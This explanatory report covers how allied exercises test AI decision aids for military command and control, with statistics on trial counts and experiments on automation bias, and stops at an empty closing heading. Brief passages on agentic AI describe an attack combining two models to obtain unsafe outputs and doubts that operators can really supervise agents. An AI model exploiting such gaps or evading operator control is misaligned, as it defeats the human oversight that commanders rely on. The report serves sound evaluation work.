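# Testing AI decision aids for multi-domain command and control in exercises with allies

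## Command and control, AI decision aids and the exercises that test them

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) focuses on the commander, defining C2 as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and implementing orders. Multi-domain operations combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, so their headquarters must interpret information that different services, and often different countries, collect in different formats. Armed forces now give these headquarters AI decision aids, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes.

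Military decision aids are older than the current wave of AI. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain that traditional aids follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. For example, a formula might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer aids extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and even specialists often find it hard to follow how they get from input to output. An engineer can check a range formula on paper but not a model that labels vehicles in drone video, so armed forces have to try the model out, and they do much of this in exercises with allied staffs and troops. It is harder to judge how far a good result in an exercise supports a claim about reliability in war.

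### One decision, from sensor report to order

In a hypothetical example, a multinational headquarters commands a force on one bank of a river. A drone from one of the contributing nations films vehicles gathering near a bridge on the far bank.

The film reaches an intelligence cell that also receives radar tracks, intercepted signals and patrol reports. In US operations centres such data largely arrive on separate systems and screens, and analysts retype them into another system. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, uses the term "swivel chair" for this work. A decision aid can first be used at this step, to pick out the vehicles in the film, match them to a radar track and an intercept, and produce one entry where an analyst would have typed several. If the software wrongly matches a military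 radio signal to a row of civilian lorries, for example, every later step starts from that error.

The entry then appears on the common operating picture, the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. NATO describes it as a single picture that combines those of the component commands and subordinate units, with layers for friendly forces, adversaries, civilians and critical infrastructure. According to NATO, a badly managed flood of information can narrow a commander's awareness, so an aid may filter the display and raise alerts. The commander helps decide what triggers an alert, because doctrine calls for a short list of critical information requirements, the facts on which an expected decision depends. Staff can propose items, but only the commander approves the list.

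Suppose the vehicles are on that list. The commander tells the staff what kind of decision is needed and how long they have, and consults the higher headquarters, the national representatives and the subordinate commanders. Meanwhile, planners develop courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for achieving the commander's aim. One might be to strike the vehicles, another to destroy the bridge, and a third to leave both alone and keep watching. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), planning starts with mission analysis. Planners then develop COAs, analyse and wargame them, and compare them, before the commander chooses and a full plan is written. An AI aid can draft a COA, simulate how it might unfold, or write the page that compares it with the others. The commander may also appoint a "red team" to challenge the plan's logic, or an outside dissenter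 to guard against groupthink. A plan drafted by software needs their scrutiny as much as any other, and under NATO's doctrine for conducting operations, commanders and planners should understand the biases that their tools may introduce.

If the commander leans towards a strike, the targeting staff take over much of the work. Durhin's (2021) slides for a conference in Bruges set out NATO's joint targeting cycle: determine the effects that the objectives require, identify the actions that would create them, select and prioritise targets, synchronise the means, and assess the results. Legal rules apply throughout. In the river case, a legal adviser would ask whether the vehicles are a lawful military target, what harm a strike would probably do to civilians, and whether the rules of engagement permit it. National caveats, the limits that governments set on the use of their own forces, may also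 decide whose aircraft can fly. An AI aid can nominate the target, suggest a weapon and estimate the damage, so the legal adviser may be reviewing a file that software largely assembled.

Finally the commander decides, and the staff turn the decision into an order. An aid can draft the order, send it to the units and track their progress. In practice, the steps in this sequence usually overlap. NATO acknowledges that staffs under time pressure do them concurrently, and that consultation and consideration run together. NATO still treats command as a human activity that carries personal responsibility and accountability. But software may already have shaped half a dozen smaller judgements that feed into the decision doctrine reserves for a person. Nadibaidze and colleagues extend the point to aids with no link to a weapon, since software that schedules transport can still affect where and how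 a force fights.

### What today's aids do

Most current aids do some mixture of four jobs. Data fusion merges reports from many sources into one description of the situation. In target nomination, the software proposes an object to attack, sometimes with a suitable weapon. Plan drafting covers courses of action, schedules and the text of orders. In a language-model query, an officer types a question in ordinary words ("which bridges on this route will carry a tank?") and the model composes an answer from the documents and data it can access.

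These jobs are not equally hard, and a platform that does one well may do another badly. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Predicting a shell's flight time is the first kind, and predicting the enemy's next move is the second. CSET also warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Nadibaidze and colleagues think even the word "support" deserves some suspicion, because it assumes that the software helps.

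**Maven Smart System** is Palantir's data-fusion and decision-support platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes Palantir's public demonstrations, in which the platform draws on more than 150 data sources, puts yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones, and recommends a weapon for each target. Palantir maintains that humans select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Maven is also used for routine staff work. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.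 The number of users is uncertain. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, while Tom's Hardware gave "more than 20,000 active users" that spring. These figures may count different things, and none of them measures how people use the software.

**NATO MSS.** NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* lists NATO's stated purposes as intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, and faster decisions. NATO also distinguished the system from the Maven programme then run by a US intelligence agency, although both include Palantir's software. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force bringing the system into use, reports in AFCEA's *NATO Task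 Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) that his team connected 15 systems to it in under a year and that military users had built just under 50 new applications on the platform. He expects hundreds of users to be building applications by the end of 2026. Letting users build their own applications helps them but makes the system harder to evaluate, because two headquarters running NATO MSS may soon be working with rather different tools.

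**Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)** is the US Army's new data and command network. It is meant to provide one common architecture in place of separate command systems that each have their own network, hardware and upgrade cycle (The Vanguard USA, *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal*, 2026). Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built the shared data layer with the Army. According to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026), nine more companies will write applications that run on it, for $93.6 million in the first year. The Army tested prototypes with two divisions and is now delivering the software to I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific. NGC2 thus includes both decision aids and the infrastructure they run on, so a report that "NGC2 worked" may refer to the network, the data layer or one application.

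Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's wider effort to connect US and allied sensors, staffs and weapons. It began in 2019 as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and the Pentagon added "Combined" in 2023 to reflect data-sharing with partner nations. GAO stresses that CJADC2 is a concept for guiding investment, not a system. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard its early slogan of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress towards CJADC2's goals. An exercise can show that data from an allied radar reached an American staff in time, but in April 2025 there was no common scale for measuring that as progress.

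### The human-AI team

None of these aids acts alone, so an evaluator needs to measure the operators and the decision aid together, as a human-AI team. CSET likewise asks what the "human-machine team as a single system" can and cannot do in a given context.

Testing an aid on its own does not show how well an operator will perform with it. Suppose an aid gives the right answer in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts every answer will also be right 90 times. A more sceptical operator who corrects five of the ten errors but wrongly overrules eight good answers will be right 87 times, three fewer than the software alone.

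Some people call the software a "teammate" to stress that people and software divide the work and adjust to each other. Others prefer "tool" because they worry that "teammate" encourages too much trust and obscures the fact that only a person can be held accountable for a decision. Evaluators can use the human-AI team as a unit of measurement without accepting either view.

### Three kinds of event

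Armed forces observe such teams in three settings. A battle-lab experiment is a short, simulated trial in which operators and developers compare tools on set problems. A command-post exercise puts real headquarters staffs in charge of simulated forces. A field exercise uses real troops and equipment, often against an opposing force (troops or staff who play the enemy). The table shows the usual pattern, though many large events mix the types.

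| Event | What is real | What is simulated | Who plays the enemy | What organisers record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle-lab experiment | Operators and the software under trial | Forces, sensor data, terrain and combat | A script, or controllers at a keyboard | Time per decision, number and quality of COAs, errors, questionnaires |
| Command-post exercise | Headquarters staffs, their procedures and often their networks | Troops, weapons, losses and most sensor data | A cell that moves enemy forces in the simulation | Orders and other staff products, message logs, observers' notes |
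| Field exercise | Troops, vehicles, radios, ground and weather | Lethal effects, and often distant strikes and higher headquarters | An opposing force with some freedom to manoeuvre | Positions, engagements, network logs, breakdowns, observers' notes |

A control staff runs the exercise. Its members write the scenario, play the organisations that are not taking part (such as a higher headquarters, a neighbouring unit or a foreign ministry), manage the timing and settle disputes. They also know what is true in the exercise world, so if a decision aid nominates a column of tanks as a target, they can check whether the simulation had tanks there. Checking this is often much harder in a war.

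Controllers use injects, which are scripted events that force players to make the decisions the organisers care about. In the river case, an inject might be a message that refugees have reached the bridge. A good inject allows more than one defensible response and arrives through the channel that would carry such news in reality.

When an effect is beyond the simulation, or too dangerous or disruptive to produce for real, controllers announce it by hand, a practice known as white carding. For example, they might give the staff a card stating that a cyber attack has shut down the supply database for six hours. This works tolerably well for training people, who can act as if the database were down. But unless someone actually cuts the feed, the AI decision aid keeps receiving clean data, and the exercise yields no evidence about how the aid behaves when its data are degraded.

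### Training, demonstrating, experimenting and testing

Exercises cost a great deal and staff time is scarce, so organisers load several purposes onto one event.

Training is supposed to improve the staff. Controllers let people make mistakes, coach them, and slow or rewind the scenario if a headquarters has fallen too far behind to learn anything. A demonstration is for an audience, perhaps a minister, an allied general or a buyer. Its organisers choose conditions in which the system is likely to work, and the vendor's engineers tend to stay close by. An experiment measures what difference a tool makes, which requires a comparison. Two similar staffs might work the same problem, one with the aid and one without, while the organisers keep everything else as constant as they can. A formal test checks a fixed version of the system against a requirement written beforehand, ideally with testers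 who have no stake in the result.

Training, demonstration, experimentation and formal testing can conflict over ordinary events. If a data feed fails on the third night and an engineer repairs it before breakfast, the training audience gets its tool back and the demonstration goes ahead. But the repair has changed the version under formal test, and if nobody logged the fault, it has also hidden a failure. Experimenters would like to run the same scenario twice, but on the second run the staff already know where the enemy is, so they learn less and the comparison is less reliable. Testers would like to cut the network at the worst possible moment, but a commander who has waited a year for this training week may refuse, and so may the host if visitors are due that afternoon.

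Practice also makes the results harder to interpret. A staff that plans faster on Friday than on Monday may have improved because of the aid, four days of working together, or familiarity with the scenario. If every staff in the exercise had the aid all week, evaluators cannot separate these effects using the records.

The US Army held Project Convergence-Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. Over ten days, according to Military Times, 10,000 participants from US and allied forces and from industry tried out software for NGC2, using 90 technologies. With so many technologies in use, it would be hard to credit a good outcome to any one of them. The Army also held a joint exercise at Fort Irwin to close the prototype phase, and afterward stated that NGC2 was ready to be scaled up. That is a conclusion about buying and fielding, so it needs the kind of evidence a formal test provides.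 GAO's 2025 audit found that the Pentagon was running activities to demonstrate selected capabilities, but that awareness of the lessons from its experiments was limited across the department.

Organisers can reduce the conflict between an exercise's purposes by ranking those purposes in advance, logging every repair, and setting aside some hours when no one changes the software and testers may cause failures. The training audience loses those hours of training.

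## What an exercise can prove about reliability

The record from hours set aside for causing failures shows what one staff and one decision aid did in one exercise. A claim about reliability in war covers a different time, a different enemy and perhaps a later version of the software, so anyone making that claim has to explain why the record supports it. Safety engineers have a standard form for that explanation.

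### The assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a British government guide, describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and organising it into a logical argument. Powell and Oswald (2024) centre their framework for AI in UK national security on the assurance case, a document that compiles the evidence on whether a system is suitable for deployment.

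In the example of the headquarters at the river, the claim might be that this version of the aid, supporting a brigade staff in open country, misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100 of the vehicles it reports. The evidence might be 200 identifications from an exercise, which the controllers checked against their own record of the simulated vehicles. The argument from that evidence to the claim holds only if the simulated sensor data resembles what real drones send back through rain and smoke, the real enemy hides its vehicles no better than the simulated one did, and nobody has changed the software since the exercise. If one of these conditions fails, all 200 identifications could be correct and the claim still false.

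Someone also has to read the assurance case critically. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can easily become rubber-stamping if the organisation buying the system does not scrutinise it closely enough.

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets out its rules for AI in *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), which tells project teams to set performance targets for a defined operating context and to demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. It also states that no one can guarantee error-free behaviour from an AI system, even within that context. A realistic claim about reliability therefore gives a failure rate and how confident the testers are in it.

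### Why AI agents strain the argument

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing throughout. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence existing test methods can justify in such systems. An AI agent is a model inside software that lets it work towards a goal over many steps. It can choose which sources to query, use tools, keep a memory between sessions and pass tasks to other agents.

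Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and sorted them into four groups. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
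|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so a sample can stand for the whole | The agent assembles its actions step by step, and similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent retrieves some of its inputs while it runs |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed before deployment | New tools, data feeds and agents can join after certification |
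| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up, and memory links one run to another |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays as it was when testers designed the test | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
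| Composability | Components behave in the assembly much as they did alone | One agent's free-text output becomes another agent's input |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | The system is opaque, its behaviour shifts, and its recommendations can arrive faster than people can review them |

One of their scenarios shows how test evidence can become outdated even without a software update. An agent maintains the operational picture at sea across changes of watch. The relieving officer inherits the previous watch's observations mixed with the agent's inferences from them, and cannot tell which is which. Those stored inferences now affect the agent's output, although they did not exist when testers certified it, and nothing prompts a retest because the software is unchanged.

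In another scenario, a planning agent delegates supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents. Each returns a sound answer, but the three answers assume different force positions and timetables. Testing any one agent alone would not reveal the fault, because it exists only in the combined plan. Human staffs used to catch some of these contradictions by talking to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations.

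Richard and colleagues infer these weaknesses from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods. They did not test an agent in a headquarters, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Their analysis covers aids such as a planning assistant that remembers last night's session and calls on other tools. It excludes rule-based software, conventional machine learning, such as a detector that labels vehicles in drone video, and language models that answer a single query without retaining context. The older test methods still largely work for aids like the detector.

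They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how an agentic system as a whole will behave, but they derive ten narrower claims that an assurance case could support if the methods mature.

Three of the ten concern specifiability. Testers could show that people trust the agent only for a delimited role and context, that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. For example, a checker that blocks any target nomination inside a no-strike zone can be tested separately, whatever the model proposes. Delimiting the role and context is harder than it looks. Developers of self-driving cars can list weather, road types and speeds, but battlefield conditions are hard to list this way, and the enemy will try to push the system outside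 them.

The three stability claims concern change over time. Testers would need to distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs, trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted, and make sure corrections spread through the agent's memory fast enough for the mission. They can lay the groundwork fairly easily by giving the agent the same planning problem many times, resetting its memory before each run, and recording how much the plans differ. Without that baseline, they cannot tell whether an odd plan is a fault or ordinary variation.

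The remaining four claims cover groups of agents. Testers would show again for the whole group what they had shown for each agent, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect capabilities or goals that emerge only in combination. To show why testing each agent separately is not enough, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, so it supports the principle but does not provide an estimate of the rate in a headquarters.

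Some of this evidence can only come from service, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding a system as a decision that its owners must keep renewing, with expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They identify supervisability, or whether an operator can really control an agent, as the largest gap, but do not assess it. Evidence on it depends on studies of people, which their set of 240 practices left out, and on a stable baseline of the agent's own performance. Until criteria exist, they write, a commitment to human oversight rests on the presence of an operator, with no evidence that oversight takes place. An exercise brings operators and software together, so it could supply some of that evidence. How much depends largely on how many decisions the organisers score.

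### Counting clean trials

Suppose testers score *n* independent decisions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, and solving for it gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models.

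The table gives the bound for several trial sizes and the chance that an aid with a known failure rate would still complete a trial without failing.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the aid fails 1 time in 100 | Chance of a clean run if it fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% | 82% |
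| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost nil | 5% |

Twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If organisers score 200 decisions per exercise, they need fifteen failure-free exercises, all with the same software.

People often misread the 95%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns software agents that learn by trial and error, explains that the confidence level describes the uncertainty from a limited sample, while the reliability threshold is the failure rate that the user will tolerate. An aid can be 95% reliable with 99% confidence, or 99% reliable with 80% confidence. If testers repeated the procedure that produces the bound, it would cover the true rate at least 95% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which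 derives the figure of 2,995 for a detector of machine-written text, notes that this is not the probability that the true rate lies below a particular bound.

The procedure also requires testers to set the number of trials beforehand. If they stop when the results look good, they need a different calculation. One failure in 200 trials raises the bound from 1.5% to about 2.35%, so a controller who dismisses a single incident as "operator error" changes the result considerably.

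### Twenty decisions in one scenario

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but decisions in an exercise rarely are. If the scenario puts the enemy in a wood that the aid handles well, the aid will probably do well on all twenty decisions about that wood. Those twenty successes are weaker evidence of reliability than twenty successes in different places.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish's work of 1965. Let *m* be the number of decisions in each scenario and *r* the correlation between decisions in the same scenario. The effective number of trials is then

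*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If 200 decisions are spread over 10 scenarios, *m* is 20. With *r* at 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, which leaves about 30 effective trials. With no failures, the upper bound rises from 1.5% to about 10%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if decisions in the same scenario always succeeded or failed together, each scenario would count as one observation. The bound for ten scenarios without failures would then be 26%.

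The assumed correlation of 0.3 is higher than most found in practice, which fall between 0 and 0.20 according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a methods paper about students taught in groups. At 0.1, the same exercise would be equivalent to 69 independent trials and the bound would be about 4%. Language model outputs can be more strongly correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt, so its 2,400 outputs, 20 per prompt, were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. The correlation for an exercise has to be estimated from that exercise's own logs.

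The correction is approximate. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formula for independent trials is a first-order shortcut, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from one scenario to the next. For 200 clean decisions in 10 scenarios and *r* = 0.3, that model gives a bound of about 5%. The two methods' bounds differ by a factor of two, but both are well above the 1.5% that organisers would get by treating all 200 decisions as independent.

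Because of the design effect, organisers get more effective trials by spreading decisions over more scenarios. With 10 scenarios and *r* = 0.3, the effective number of trials can never exceed 33, however many decisions each scenario contains. Spreading the same 200 decisions over 40 short scenarios gives about 91 effective trials and a bound near 3%. This design suits testers better than trainers, because a staff learns more from one long, connected problem than from 40 short ones.

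### When people check the advice

So far the calculations have treated a failure as a single event, but a human-AI team's error rate depends on its operators as well as on the aid. Let *e* be the aid's error rate, *a* the share of its errors that operators accept, and *o* the share of its correct advice that they wrongly override. The team's error rate is

*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *o*.

Suppose an aid is right 97% of the time, about the rate reported in one battle-lab experiment with allied crews. If operators accept half of the aid's errors, the team errs in 1.5% of cases. If they also wrongly override 2% of its good advice, the team errs in another 1.94%. The team's total error rate is then about 3.4%, compared with 3% for the aid alone.

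The calculation assumes that operators always find the right answer when they reject bad advice and always reach a wrong one when they override good advice. It also assumes that their habits do not vary with the difficulty of the case and that all errors are equally harmful. The last assumption matters most in war. Suppose that acting on the aid's error is ten times as harmful as wrongly overriding it, because the first strikes a civilian convoy and the second delays a legitimate attack. Per 100 decisions, the aid alone would then cause 30 units of harm and the team about 17, so the checking would be well worth having even though it produced more errors.

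Whether operators reduce errors also depends on the aid's accuracy. With the same operators and an aid that is right only 90% of the time, the team's error rate is 6.8%, against 10% for the aid alone. As the aid improves, operators have fewer errors to catch and more good advice to wrongly override. If the aid is right 97% of the time, operators who catch half its errors must wrongly override less than about 1.5% of its good advice to do better than the aid alone.

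Evaluators could hardly detect any of this in an ordinary exercise. They would need roughly 25,000 recommendations in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3.4% error rate from a 3% one. Kaur calculates that even a difference as large as a halving of a 1% failure rate takes about 3,700 trials of each of the two systems to detect.

Measuring how people respond to errors is more practical, but errors are scarce. At 97% accuracy, 100 recommendations contain about three. Even if the staff catch all three, the 95% upper bound on their rate of missing errors is 63%, so the result is consistent with a staff that would accept more than half of the errors it meets. There is also about a 5% chance that the 100 recommendations contain no errors, in which case the exercise cannot show whether people would have caught one.

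Evaluators can solve the shortage of natural errors by planting mistakes, called seeded errors, in the aid's output. It would take about 1,000 recommendations to produce 30 natural errors. If the staff catch all of 30 seeded errors, the upper bound on the share they accept falls to just under 10%. If they catch 15, evaluators can put the true share between 31% and 69%, a wide range but enough to show that human checking is a weak safeguard.

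Kaur argues that an evaluator who finds no dangerous capability in a model must first show that the test can detect that capability in a model known to have it. Laboratories almost never report this detection rate. An exercise report that "operators remained in control" has the same weakness if nobody knows how many errors there were for them to catch.

Seeding 30 errors in 100 recommendations would make the aid look unreliable, and the staff would start checking everything. To keep its apparent accuracy at 90%, evaluators would have to spread the 30 errors over about 400 recommendations. The errors should also resemble the aid's natural ones, such as a bus labelled as an armoured carrier in poor light, because even inattentive staff would notice an absurd mistake. If the staff know that evaluators are planting errors, they may check more carefully than they would in war. Laboratory studies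 can control these conditions better, and they have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

### What exercises reveal, and what they seldom reveal

Exercises are good at exposing frequent and visible problems. A broken connection between an allied radar and the common operating picture shows up the first time someone needs the track. Excessive workload shows up as unread alerts, late orders and officers who stop opening the aid's explanations. Confusing procedures show up when the intelligence cell and the targeting cell each believe the other has verified a nomination. Gross failures also appear quickly: if an aid gets one decision in five wrong, 14 independent trials give a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

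An exercise provides limited evidence about rare errors, for the reasons given above, and about how the aid will perform against an enemy who adapts. The clean-trial formula assumes a constant failure rate, but an opponent who discovers that a certain arrangement of decoys fools the aid will use it every day, so the rate will rise. An opposing force may find such a trick during a two-week exercise if the organisers give it the freedom to try, but a real enemy has months, captured equipment and a much stronger motive.

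Players also know that a wrong strike in an exercise kills nobody. In war, fear or the death of a colleague might make an officer rely on the aid more heavily or stop trusting it altogether. Organisers can create fatigue and time pressure, but they can hardly make players believe that their own lives depend on the next recommendation, so the habits measured in an exercise may not carry over to combat.

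No number of extra trials in an exercise can close these gaps. In Kaur's formal statement, a clean result on one distribution of cases puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless some further assumption links the two. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images. A version trained on Houston would not necessarily perform well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, and operators do not always notice the drop in performance. Similarly, a decision aid that works well in an exercise on a desert range in California might not work well in a war in Baltic forests.

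A fourth gap is that an exercise cannot show how a system will behave after a software update, which can come within days. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes tying each piece of evidence to a specific configuration, with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Changing a component then invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. A new map display might invalidate the measurements of how fast operators spot an alert but not the tests of the vehicle detector. A new underlying model would invalidate nearly everything. Srivastava says that no one has validated the scheme. It would also work less well for the maritime agent that changes through its own memory, because no component changes and the evidence would stand until its expiry date forced a retest.

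### Finding faults takes fewer trials

Exercise organisers can fairly answer most of this arithmetic by saying that they are usually looking for faults, not certifying anything. They need only one reproducible failure to prove that a fault exists, though they cannot rule one out however many clean runs they complete. The MOD's rules follow the same logic. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until the appropriate level reviews it, and nobody has to estimate a failure rate first.

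Fault-finders also don't have to sample fairly, so they can go straight to the cases that look dangerous, such as two units with similar names or a feed that freezes without an error message. Kaur uses an invented example to show how informative this can be. Suppose a skilled attack campaign exposes a bad system 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the question is whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that, one campaign that raises no alarm is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts without a failure. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many probes it contains, and it provides no evidence if it raises the alarm as often on good systems as on bad ones.

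Tests designed to find faults do not give a failure rate. If testers choose the twenty hardest cases they can think of and the aid fails in eight, that does not mean it will fail 40% of the time in ordinary use. Fixing the eight faults also does not show that few remain.

Organisers can use the failures that occur in ordinary, unselected play to estimate roughly what remains undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies the chance that the next case will bring a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. One of the bounds it examines uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If most known types have appeared only once, many more probably remain unseen. The standard estimate divides the number of types seen once by the number of trials. If a staff logs twelve types of failure in 200 decisions and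 eight of them occurred once, about 4% of further decisions would reveal a new type. Clustering makes this estimate less certain too, but the count requires only a log that records the type of each failure.

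## Laboratory studies of how people rely on AI advice

In a laboratory, experimenters choose when the advice will be wrong, and they can give the same problem to people with and without the advice. This lets them measure automation bias (accepting bad advice because it comes from a computer) separately from algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice for the same reason). An exercise tends to mix the two. Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

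Relying on AI advice is not the same as trusting it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an act, and notes that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. Operators' reports of trust, such as those from the Air Force's battle-lab sprints, can't show whether that trust was warranted.

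### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants did a simple military task, deciding from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In each round they gave a first answer, received advice, and could then keep their answer or switch. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

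People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, switching rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured this background by combining familiarity, factual knowledge and use, and their model predicts a switching rate of 20% for people with the least, 25% for people with a modest amount and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

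But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by following a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who is open to advice than about who is misled by it. The task resembles a junior operator's work at a screen, but has little in common with the work of a planning staff, who have hours and can consult each other.

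### West Point cadets

Few experiments have tested military people this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its findings as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, though the participants were cadets, not serving officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same aircraft task. The study compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

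Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice. They estimate from their model that when the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%).

The cadets did no better than the civilians when the advice was good. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Both figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The trial counts match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The automation bias figures of 8% and 18% understate that bias, because wrong advice that matched a wrong first answer couldn't cause a switch either.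 Among people whose first answer was right, the share who switched to a wrong one may be much higher.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The experimenters randomised accuracy, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but it would be one only if the description were informative. A vendor's exaggerated claims about testing might therefore sway trained people more than untrained ones.

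Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets averaged 77% in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52%, so they could do the task and most of the civilians could not. Kahn and colleagues adjust for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did, in nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, and 45% of those invited completed the survey.

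### When a person and an AI beat either alone

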